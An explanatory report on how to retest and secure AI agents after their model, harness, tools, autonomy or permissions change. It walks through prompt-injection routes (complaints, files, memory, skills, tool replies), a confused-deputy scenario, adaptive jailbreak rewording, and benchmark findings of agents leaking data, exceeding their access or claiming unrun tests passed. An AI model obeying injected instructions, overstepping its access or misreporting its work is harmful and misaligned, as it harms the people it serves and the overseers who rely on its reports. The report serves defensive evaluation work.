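# Testing and securing AI agents when their models, tools, autonomy or access change

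## Why does an agent's test result stop applying?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. For example, a chatbot might only draft a reply to an unhappy customer, while an agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, refunds the money and closes the ticket. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists coding, research, customer service and operating desktop software among their common uses. Researchers have not settled on one definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. They warn that research teams may evaluate very different systems under the same name.

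Developers test agents before release and then keep changing them. They switch to a newer model, connect another service, remove an approval step or give the agent access to another database. A test result is evidence about the version tested, and how much of that evidence still applies after a change depends on which part of the agent changed.

### The parts of an agent

An online shop might want an agent to answer refund requests. The agent is built around a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a database or move money by itself, so it needs a harness, the software around it that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes this division of labour as the model proposing and the harness managing execution.

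A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call. The shop's agent has four: an identity check, an order lookup, a refund function and a way to send messages. Memory is text kept from earlier conversations. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, distinguishes two ways of supplying it to the model. The harness can fetch relevant notes before every turn, or it can offer memory as another tool and let the model decide when to use it.

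Permissions are the data and actions that the systems around an agent let it access, regardless of its instructions. A model told to keep refunds under $100 will usually comply, but if the payment service rejects any larger refund from the agent's account, the limit holds whatever the model writes. The autonomy level is how far the agent may go before a person must approve, review or take over. At launch, a shop employee approves every refund.

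A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The harness combines the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, any stored notes about this customer and the new message, and sends them to the model. The model returns a request to run the identity check. The harness runs the check, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, which returns a request for the order record and then one for a $60 refund. The harness holds the refund request until an employee approves it. The payment service confirms that the amount is within the agent's limit and issues the refund. The model writes a confirmation, and the harness sends it and stores a note of the exchange.

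Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a similar job. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The test also checks the shop's records to confirm that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can claim to have done these things when it hasn't. A model's output varies between runs, so testers run each task several times. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence even before anything changes.

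Such a test measures one configuration, meaning a particular combination of model, harness, tools, autonomy level and permissions. *When Agents Fail* writes an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and says that no one can interpret a score without knowing both, plus the task conditions. The shop's configuration at launch looks like this.

| Part | The refund agent at launch |
|---|---|
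| Model | One named version from one developer |
| Harness | Agent software with the shop's instructions and notes from past conversations |
| Tools | Identity check, order lookup, refunds, messages |
| Autonomy level | An employee approves every refund |
| Permissions | Can read the orders of the customer it is serving; can refund up to $100 |

### Tendency and reach

A change to anything in this table can alter what the agent tends to do, what it is able to do, or both. Its tendency is how it usually behaves in a given situation, which testers can only estimate by running it many times and counting how often it does each thing. Its reach is everything its tools, permissions and approval rules would let it do if it tried. In principle, an engineer can work out an agent's reach from its accounts and settings without running it.

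Zhang and Zhang (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* They separate competence (what the agent can infer or plan) from affordance (what actions the harness lets it express) and authority (what effects the surrounding system will permit). Affordance and authority together make up the agent's reach. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker but whose authorisation forbids placing one. The distinction is useful in practice because, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues, an organisation that cannot change what a model is capable of can still choose which opportunities to act it gives the model.

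**A new model** mainly changes what the agent tends to do. The shop's tools and limits stay the same, but a different model now chooses among the tools. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warned developers of such differences. At higher effort settings in a coding product, the new model started subagents (further agents working under it) to review its own work, which its predecessor had not done on the same tasks. A prompt line asking for an answer without deliberation, which the older model usually followed, no longer stopped the new one from thinking at medium effort and above. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* noted that the previous release, at low effort, was more likely than its own predecessor to answer from memory instead of searching. With that habit, the refund agent could quote last year's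 returns policy. Both documents advise developers to run their own tests again.

A new model can also reveal access that nobody had noticed. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison left a new model working on a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and came back to find it opening browser windows on his machine. He had not asked for browser automation and had been fairly sure that the software could not do it, but the agent could do it by running commands on his computer. So an engineer who lists an agent's access from its settings may miss some of it, and a model that behaves differently can then use what was missed.

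**A new tool** extends an agent's reach, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the shop adds a function that changes the bank account to which refunds go. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, treats an agent's tools as defining the actions it can take, and counts access to bank accounts among the additions that make those actions consequential. A new tool can also shift the agent's tendency, because the model reads each tool's description when choosing which to use. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The tool's replies also go back into the model's input and may contain instructions.

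**Fewer approvals** let an agent do more even if the model's output stays the same. Once the shop lets refunds under $100 go through unreviewed, a mistaken request that an employee would have caught becomes a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should have human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. If the shop only switches off the approval screen, the model may get no sign of the change, but also telling the model that nobody is watching can change its behaviour. Anthropic recommends an instruction of that kind for long unattended tasks with Fable 5.1, and cautions that it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

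**Wider access** is the easiest change to overlook, because the agent's test score may stay the same. If testing found one wrong refund in every 200 requests, the shop should expect about five in 1,000 requests, costing at most $500 under the $100 limit. If the shop raises the limit to $5,000, the same five errors could cost $25,000.

A test result can also stop applying through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to change the agent. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which agents built on six models answered questions about the US midterm elections. Hagar fixed the search results in advance and varied a short stored memory about the user. A memory stating a preference for one publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Choosing sources is very different from paying refunds, but the experiment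 isolates the cause unusually well, and an agent with memory gathers notes like this every day. Zhang and Zhang add that the consequences of an agent's actions can become heavier even when no component changes, as when a coding agent moves from testing code to publishing it with the same model, harness and tools.

### Terms for testing and control

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a data lookup agent that sends out raw customer records instead of the summary it was asked to send. For the refund agent, the hidden instructions might be in a complaint or an attached document.

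The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, in which the agent does the harmful thing. If testers plant 200 injected complaints and the agent pays out on six, the rate is 3%. That figure measures the agent's tendency to pay out under those attacks and in that configuration. The size of the payouts depends on the agent's reach.

A regression test is repeated after a change to check whether something that worked has got worse. Anthropic advises teams to build these tests from tasks the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that any drop suggests a problem. The shop might keep 50 ordinary refund requests and test the updated agent on them before each release.

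Testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach real systems. For the refund agent, the sandbox contains a copy of the order database and a simulated payment service, so no one loses money if the agent pays out on an injected complaint.

A gate is a rule that sets what evidence is needed before an agent is given more autonomy or broader permissions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches one for a coding agent. The safety claim for that agent covers a stated model version, harness and permission set. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until it has been re-evaluated.

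Rollback returns an agent to an earlier version or to narrower autonomy and permissions. The shop could go back to last month's model to change how the agent tends to behave, or keep the new model and have employees approve refunds again to limit what the agent can do on its own.

### An approval that went stale

Six agencies from five countries published the joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. One of its scenarios shows how an approval can remain in place after the facts behind it have changed. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

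An organisation uses an agent to handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it evaluates those permissions "only at initial deployment". Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had rated low-risk, and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted agent's identity. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, where someone with few rights gets a more privileged party to act for them.

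The agent had too much access from the first day, and its surroundings changed afterwards. A regression test on ordinary purchase orders could have kept passing throughout. The missing check was a second review of the agent's permissions, and of what each connected tool could do with them, once other systems had come to depend on the agent.

Approvals can also become outdated much faster. The agencies note that if software checks an agent's entitlements only at start-up and not at each action, an attacker can exploit the old "allow" decision later in the same session. In their example, which is close to the shop's case, a support agent with a compromised scheduling component keeps using cached authorisations, and the attacker moves from there to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

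Cancelling every approval after any small change would be safe but impractical. Zhang and Zhang observe that a rule tied to the agent's exact state would reject many harmless updates, while a rule based only on the list of tools would miss a new model, a new memory or a new phase of the task. They propose specifying in advance, for each grant of authority, which kinds of change leave it valid. Their proposal is a formal model, and they have not yet measured how often authority drifts in practice or how much overhead their scheme would add.

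The number of possible configurations also grows quickly. With two models, three sets of tools, two autonomy levels and two sets of permissions, the shop already has 24. Which tests should it repeat after which change? How should the results affect the agent's freedom, and who should set that rule before the results are in? What do governments tell organisations to do, now that several publish advice on the subject?

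## How do you test whether a new model makes an agent worse?

Suppose the online shop moves its refund agent to a newer model but keeps the same tools, limits and approval rules. Programmers routinely test changes to ordinary software by running the changed program on a collection of inputs with known correct outputs and treating any mismatch as a fault. This works because a program normally gives the same output for the same input, and because somebody can say beforehand what that output should be.

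An agent may behave differently each time it runs the same test. Chawla and Koul note in *Chronicle* (2026) that a model's replies can vary between runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. A small difference in the first reply can lead to a different tool call, which changes every later step. The tools also read live data, so the orders in the database have changed since last month, and the courier's tracking service may be down. More than one output can also be correct. When a customer reports a broken lamp, one run might refund it straight away while another asks for a photograph first, and the shop might accept either. A failed test could therefore mean that the new model is worse, that the same agent had an unlucky run, that an outside service changed, or that the test was too strict.

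### A frozen test suite

The shop freezes the tasks, a copy of the order data and the scoring rules. It then runs the old and new versions of the agent on every task in the sandbox, several times each, with only the model changed. If somebody rewrites the agent's instructions in the same week, nobody can tell which change moved the score, so the new model should run first with the old instructions and then with the rewritten ones. The old version needs a fresh run too, because the services the agent uses may have changed since it was last scored. When a test turns out to be wrong, the shop corrects it and reruns both versions.

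An overall score can mislead. Say the test suite has 40 ordinary refund requests and ten from impostors who should fail the identity check. The old version handles 34 of the ordinary requests and all ten impostors correctly, for a total of 44. The new version handles 39 ordinary requests and eight impostors correctly, so its total rises to 47 even though it now pays two people it should have refused.

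Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and setting a separate requirement for each group. In their example, an assistant that writes backend code must produce database code that passes more than 95% of the time, structured output that is always in the right format, and code with no security violations. An update that misses any of these requirements goes to review, even if its average score is high. They say they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and leave open how to calibrate them.

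### Checking the steps as well as the answer

An agent can get the right result in the wrong way. The refund agent might pay a genuine customer the right amount without verifying their identity, and it would still pass a test that checks only the payment.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, for detecting when a new model makes an agent worse. The agent's software records each memory use, model call and tool use as a separate entry in a log called a trace. Testers then write assertions, statements that must be true of the trace, such as "the identity check comes before any refund". A program checks the assertions after every change and stops the release if one is false. Testers can then use the trace to find the step that went wrong.

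The shop's tests should check only what must be true on every acceptable route. For example, a test that requires the order lookup to be the second call would fail a new model that found an acceptable shorter route.

Kohl and colleagues also replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared replies. Programmers can then test the rest of the agent quickly and get the same result every time, which is useful when they change the harness or a tool. A mock can't show whether a new model is worse, because it replaces the part that changed. For a model upgrade, the assertions have to run on traces from the new model.

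Some tasks have no single correct answer to check against. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies an existing technique, metamorphic testing, to these tasks. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and compares the two results. For example, shuffling the documents an agent reads should not change the facts in its answer, and changing the customer's name in a complaint should not change the refund. If the agent almost always follows such a rule with the old model but breaks it noticeably more often with the new one, it has got worse in that respect.

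### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the old version passes 90 of 100 runs and the new one passes 84. That six-point drop could be due to chance. The variance of a pass rate p measured over n runs is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate sets of runs add up. Here the total is 0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100, or about 0.0022, and its square root, the standard error of the drop, is about 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 4.7 points, so the new model could be anywhere from about 3 points better to 15 points worse, and 100 runs of each version are too few to tell whether it is worse. With 1,000 runs of each and the same pass rates, the interval is a drop of about 3 to 9 points, which is good evidence that the new model is worse.

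Bhardwaj accounts for this uncertainty by allowing three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole interval for its pass rate lies above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the required rate, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs and passes after 200.

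When comparing two versions, the tester also names the smallest drop in performance worth acting on. Finding no significant difference then counts as a pass only if there were enough runs to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise, a team could approve any model by testing it too little.

Bhardwaj calculates that each version needs about 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d² runs for a 90% chance of catching a drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates and d is the drop. That means 534 runs of each version for a fall from 90% to 84%, and 215 for a fall from 90% to 80%. *AgentAssay* elsewhere quotes about 100 runs for a ten-point drop, which fits only an agent that passed almost every run before the change. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model, even 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

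Pairing is a cheap way to bring the number down. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the tester compares them task by task. The 90 and 84 passes might come from 100 tasks like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 82 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 8 |

The two versions get the same result on 90 of the tasks, so the comparison depends on the other ten. The new model does worse on eight of those and better on two. Pairing narrows the interval for the drop from between −3 and +15 points to between roughly 0 and 12. That is still not conclusive, but the same precision without pairing would take more than twice as many runs. To match the precision of the 1,000 unpaired runs of each version, the shop would need about 430 paired tasks. Pairing saves more runs the more often the two versions fail on the same tasks, and almost none if their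 failures are unrelated.

Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for testing many tasks. A thousand runs over ten refund requests show very precisely how the agent handles those ten requests, but not how it handles the rest of the shop's mail.

A tester can also check results as they come in and stop early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the evidence after each run and stops when the total crosses one of two boundaries. The tester has to fix these boundaries in advance, because stopping whenever the score looks good would let bad versions through. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, while the fixed plan used 100. But every agent in those experiments passed every run, which is when a sequential test can approve a version soonest. For an agent whose true pass rate is exactly the required 90%, Bhardwaj calculates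 an average of about 52 runs.

Large test suites are prone to false alarms. If the shop tests 50 scenarios separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 92%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario, which takes more runs, and detecting rare failures takes even more.

### Average success and consistency

An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs will get ten independent runs in a row right only about 60% of the time. A shop that uses the agent to handle ten refunds an hour would see at least one mistake in about four of every ten hours.

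Two agents with the same average can also fail in different ways. One may have a 95% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, while another always passes 95 of them and always fails the other five. If the tester runs each task ten times, the first agent will pass all ten runs on about 60 tasks and the second on 95. The second agent's failures are much easier to manage, because the shop can find the five tasks it fails and give them to an employee. A new model can turn the second kind of agent into the first without changing the average, so testers should report how many tasks the agent passed every time, along with the average.

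Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this gap in current models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They reached 100% when one success in four was enough, so they could do the tasks but sometimes failed anyway. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored 80 points lower when it had to be right consistently than when one success in four was enough.

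These figures don't transfer directly to agents. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than typical easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a refund agent that reads text would avoid most of those errors. The prompts also involve one question and one answer, with no tools. An agent takes many steps per task, so occasional mistakes have more chances to affect the result.

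### Replaying a recorded run

When an agent makes a bad mistake in real use, the team running it gains a test case it might never have thought of, provided it can reproduce the mistake. Rerunning the agent rarely works, for the same reasons that agents are hard to test. Chawla and Koul, who work at Microsoft, built Chronicle to get around this problem.

With Chronicle, developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to send the task next. Chronicle records the input and output at each point during a run, and can then replay the whole run without calling the model. A more useful option is cut-point replay, in which the tester picks some points to run live with new code while Chronicle supplies the recorded results for the others. Testers can turn a recorded incident into a regression test by adding one assertion, such as "the refund tool refused this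 payment".

Chawla and Koul tried it on six incidents. In one, a request to trade about $1,000 of stock turned into a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In another, the agent used an order number as the refund amount. Each incident came with three versions of the tool: the faulty one, one repaired with a safeguard, and one with a harmless edit. In all six cases, the cut-point tests failed the faulty version and passed the other two. A simpler method failed all three versions every time because it replayed every result from the recording instead of running the tool's code.

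They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would detect. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the simpler method caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 affected details that the assertions were designed to ignore, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. Each recording covers one input, so a tool can pass the test and still fail on a slightly different request.

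The study is small, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. They also used simulated models that always gave the same replies, so they have not shown how well replay handles a real model's variation, which matters a good deal for a model upgrade. A tester could run the new model live and let Chronicle supply the tools' recorded results, but Chronicle matches calls by name and position in the sequence. If the new model makes an extra call, the replay stops with an error. If it makes the same number of calls but looks up a different customer order, it could receive the old order's details. Replay therefore works best when the model stays the same and somebody has repaired a tool or the harness. With a new model, replay can recreate the situation just before the mistake, but the agent then needs a sandbox with working copies of its tools.

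### Breaking the agent on purpose

If a new model passes every test, either the model is fine or the tests are weak. Software engineers use mutation testing to find out which. They put a small fault into the program, creating a mutant, and check whether any test fails. The altered tools in the Chronicle study were ordinary mutants, made by changing program code.

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* extends the idea to the other parts of an agent with twelve kinds of mutation, each of which changes one component. A tester can edit the instructions by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering the text, adding irrelevant material or deleting a line. They can remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or put misleading information in a tool's description. They can replace the model with a rival or an older version. They can also shorten the material the agent reads, pad it with irrelevant passages or rearrange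 it.

An agent's output varies even when nothing has changed, so a different answer does not prove that the tests have caught a mutant. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as caught if the verdict changes, if the pass rate moves by a significant and large enough amount, or if the general pattern of outputs shifts. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants caught, excluding those that behave just like the original. For example, the shop could delete the line in its agent's instructions that requires an identity check. If all 50 refund tests still pass, the suite probably has no test in which an impostor asks for a refund, and its results for a new model are less reliable than they seemed.

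The experiments in *AgentAssay* don't yet show that this works. They included 7,605 runs on five models, in online shopping, customer support and coding, and cost $227. For the mutation runs, Bhardwaj reports the tokens used, the cost and the response time, but no mutation scores. The typical run produced about 100 to 560 tokens (words or parts of words), so the tasks were short compared with the jobs many agents do. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation.

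Bhardwaj reduces each run to a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of 14 measurements such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so ordinary pass/fail testing had no extra failures to find and detected changes with 0% power, against 86% for a statistical test on the fingerprints. The fingerprints picked up differences in behaviour, which might be harmless or even improvements. They could still give early warning that a new model works differently and that somebody should read a sample of its runs.

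*AgentAssay* also advertises checks that analyse runs already on file, at no extra cost. These checks can't show whether a new model is worse, because the recorded runs all come from the old one. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a candidate version always takes some live runs.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

A team that changes its agent every day can't practically run the full test suite each time. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) try to find the areas that got worse by running only a small part of the suite. They tested their method on a coding agent with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the agent has to fix real bugs in open-source software.

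CASPER begins with a full run of the old version. It uses the logs to calculate ten measures of how the agent worked on each task, such as the share of its turns spent on testing and whether it kept editing the same file. A search algorithm sorts the tasks into groups of about five to nineteen. The tasks in a group resemble one another on these measures, and the old version solved nearly all of them or hardly any. After a change, the team runs the new version on one to four tasks from each group. CASPER uses the results to rank the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them, and the team uses its remaining runs on the groups at the top of the list. With 52 groups, the sampling step takes 52 to 208 runs, compared with 500 for the whole suite.

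Muse and colleagues tried four changes, and their data show how much an average can hide.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New wording, mainly about how to submit work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

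Both model upgrades raised the overall score, but after each one the agent did worse on some groups of tasks. In the third row, the developers had mostly reworded the instructions for handing in finished work. Few people would think that change worth a full retest, yet the agent's score fell by almost six points.

Some groups may have got worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues count any rise in a group's failure rate, so one extra failure in a group of five is enough. CASPER also forms the groups from the old version's results. If a few of the old successes were lucky, a group with a perfect record will tend to look worse on a second run, even if nothing has changed. Running the old version twice would show how many groups look worse for this reason.

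CASPER's ranking beat a random order in every trial. It improved a measure of how early the worsened groups appear in the list by between 8% (with one task per group) and 49% (with three), depending on the change. The upgrade from Sonnet to Opus was among the harder cases, with gains of 14% from one task per group and 46% from four. Muse and colleagues balanced the data for these comparisons so that half the groups had got worse, but in the actual Sonnet upgrade about one in seven had. The method also needs records of earlier changes, and its measures are specific to coding, so the refund agent would need its own. For now CASPER is a reasonable way to decide which tasks to run first, but a team about to release a new model should still run all of them.

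### Changes nobody announced

All of this assumes the shop knows when its model has changed. Most companies use a model that runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change it without telling them. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats this instability as a separate risk category in fields like clinical research, because a product can pass validation and later behave differently with no visible change to its own code.

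Chishti and colleagues looked for both announced and unannounced changes. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and compared the results. Results were mostly stable for tasks involving databases and logins, but not for tasks that required structured output. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 signalled errors differently from other versions. These differences might not bother a person reading the code, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

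Chishti and colleagues also suggest that the provider may have silently changed something between two days of testing. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests on the first day, but the model's code failed a test for safe encoding the next day. Sonnet 4.5's results were stable across both days.

A change at the provider is possible, but the evidence is thin. The study ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through the Claude website, which showed a model's name but not its exact version. Identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in the next. A task that fails one time in five will pass three times in a row about half the time, so a clean first day followed by a failure can happen without any change at the provider. The study tested seven models, all older than Claude Fable 5.2, on single prompts rather than as agents. The paper presents this work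 as a trial of the method, and it is best read that way.

The evidence that unannounced changes happen is firmer. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse while the developer interface stayed the same. One, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests.

The standard precaution is version pinning, where the shop specifies one exact version of the model in its settings, if the provider offers that, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer release. The shop then upgrades when it chooses, after running its tests. Programmers have long done the same with other people's code. The shop should also record the full configuration behind every test result, because pinning the model gives little protection if the other parts keep changing.

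A pin fixes which model the shop asks for, but faults in the provider's computers, like those of August 2025, can still affect a pinned model. Running a small set of tests every day on the unchanged agent would give some warning, as long as the shop compares results over many days instead of reacting to each failure. A pin also stops working when the provider retires that version, so the shop should test the replacement well before then, while it can still run both on the same tasks.

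## Is the same model equally safe inside different agent software?

Suppose the online shop keeps its model pinned but moves the refund agent to a different harness, perhaps for better memory or a lower price. The developer's published safety report may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. In 2026, several groups of researchers ran the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks. The rate of harmful actions sometimes differed severalfold between harnesses, and the safest model in one harness was not always the safest in another. Some harnesses made little difference, and a few made the model safer.

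### One model, several harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 test cases in which a user asks for something harmless, but a file, message or web page that the agent handles contains an attacker's instruction. The cases cover six kinds of work, including setting up connections, installing extensions and making payments. An attack succeeds if the attacker gets the intended result, such as a leaked password. Bai and colleagues ran each case three times on each of 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot). Another model, GPT-5.4, read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had succeeded. On a sample of 360 runs, its verdicts matched programmed checks 89.7% of the time.

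Four of the models ran in all three harnesses, with these attack success rates:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 did what the attacker wanted more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, although it completed the user's own task in over 92% of runs in both. Even if each case counts only once, the 95% interval for the difference in attack success rates is about 32 to 52 percentage points. That difference is too large to be due to chance or to a judge that is wrong in one run out of ten.

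A team choosing a model based on the OpenClaw column would pick MiniMax M3, but in Nanobot that model's rate was twice GLM-5.2's. No harness was safest for every model either. Hermes had the lowest rate for MiniMax M3 and the highest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. If the refund agent can't use the payment tool, it can't pay a fraudster. To account for this, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that needs similar skills. It scores a configuration's safety only on tasks whose twin the configuration completed in all four attempts. Programs then check whether harm occurred, for example by searching a server's log for a planted password. The nine types of harm include leaking data, deleting protected files and claiming that tests passed when nobody ran them. A task counts as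 compromised if any of four runs causes the harm.

Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding harnesses. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It passed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both harnesses, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the gap. Changing the model can matter almost as much as changing the harness. Within Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the harmless tasks, but the attack success rate was 24.3% for Qwen3.8-Max and 63.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

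### Harm that the final answer doesn't show

A harness keeps material between jobs, so an attack can take effect long after it enters the system. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 328 cases of this kind. An attacker's material enters through one of seven routes, including the agent's memory, a skill (a saved set of instructions for some type of task), a tool connection, and the summary of an earlier session. Later, the user makes an innocent request, and the agent may act on what the attacker planted.

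Zhang and colleagues score each run by how far the attack gets: 100 points if the agent never touches the planted material, 20 if it attempts the harmful action but fails, and 10 or 0 if the harm occurs. They ran each case once in each of seven harnesses, most of them with different models, and then tested six models in Claude Code.

GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 62.3 points in Codex, with an attack success rate of 4.0%, and 39.4 points in Claude Code, with a rate of 16.9%. Inside Claude Code, the rate ranged from 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3% with MiniMax M2.5. To confirm that the planted material was responsible, Zhang and colleagues took one configuration and separately removed the tampered source, its storage and the later request that triggered it. Each removal reduced attack success from 25.8% to 2.5% or less.

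Some of the gap for GPT-5.6-Sol may come from an incompatibility between the model and Claude Code. OpenAI's models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness has to send it back with the next request. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in a later version of Claude Code and found that it dropped every encrypted block they checked, so the model couldn't continue its earlier reasoning. They left such pairings out of their comparison. A company that runs GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code may still get the lower score, but that score is weak evidence about how Claude Code handles Anthropic's own models.

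Agents can also break rules when no one is attacking them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a set of 210 ordinary tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, mostly to test teams of agents with separate roles. An agent commits a violation if it uses a forbidden tool, opens a record outside its task or shares information it should have withheld, even if the team's final answer is correct. Programs compare the full log of each run with rules that the agents can't see, and a score of 1 means no violations.

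Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, with three of the models running in two harnesses each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 in OpenClaw and 0.53 in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 and 0.43. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the many extra actions it took in Codex. All three models completed more of the work in their own developer's harness.

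### Comparing an agent with the bare model

Developers run many of their safety tests on the bare model, so the most direct check is to compare an agent with the same model on its own. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) made this comparison in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, using 50 harmful chemistry requests, four GPT models and five harnesses for scientific work. They used three AI judges to assess whether each answer meaningfully advanced the request, and counted it as harmful if it did. They did not have experts check whether the chemistry was correct.

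With plainly worded requests, the effect depended on the harness. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer at least once in three attempts for 2% of requests. That rate rose to 72% inside the harness DrugAgent but stayed at 2% inside STELLA. The rate for GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, changed by no more than two percentage points in any harness.

Lee and colleagues also used an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording the request based on the model's replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model was inside a harness. The 2% probably understates how vulnerable the bare model was, because a simple rewording with no adaptation got harmful answers from it on 26% of requests. An attacker who tried both methods on the bare model would therefore have succeeded on at least 26%. A rise from 26% to 60% is still large,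 but Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per configuration because of its cost, so nobody knows how much the results would vary.

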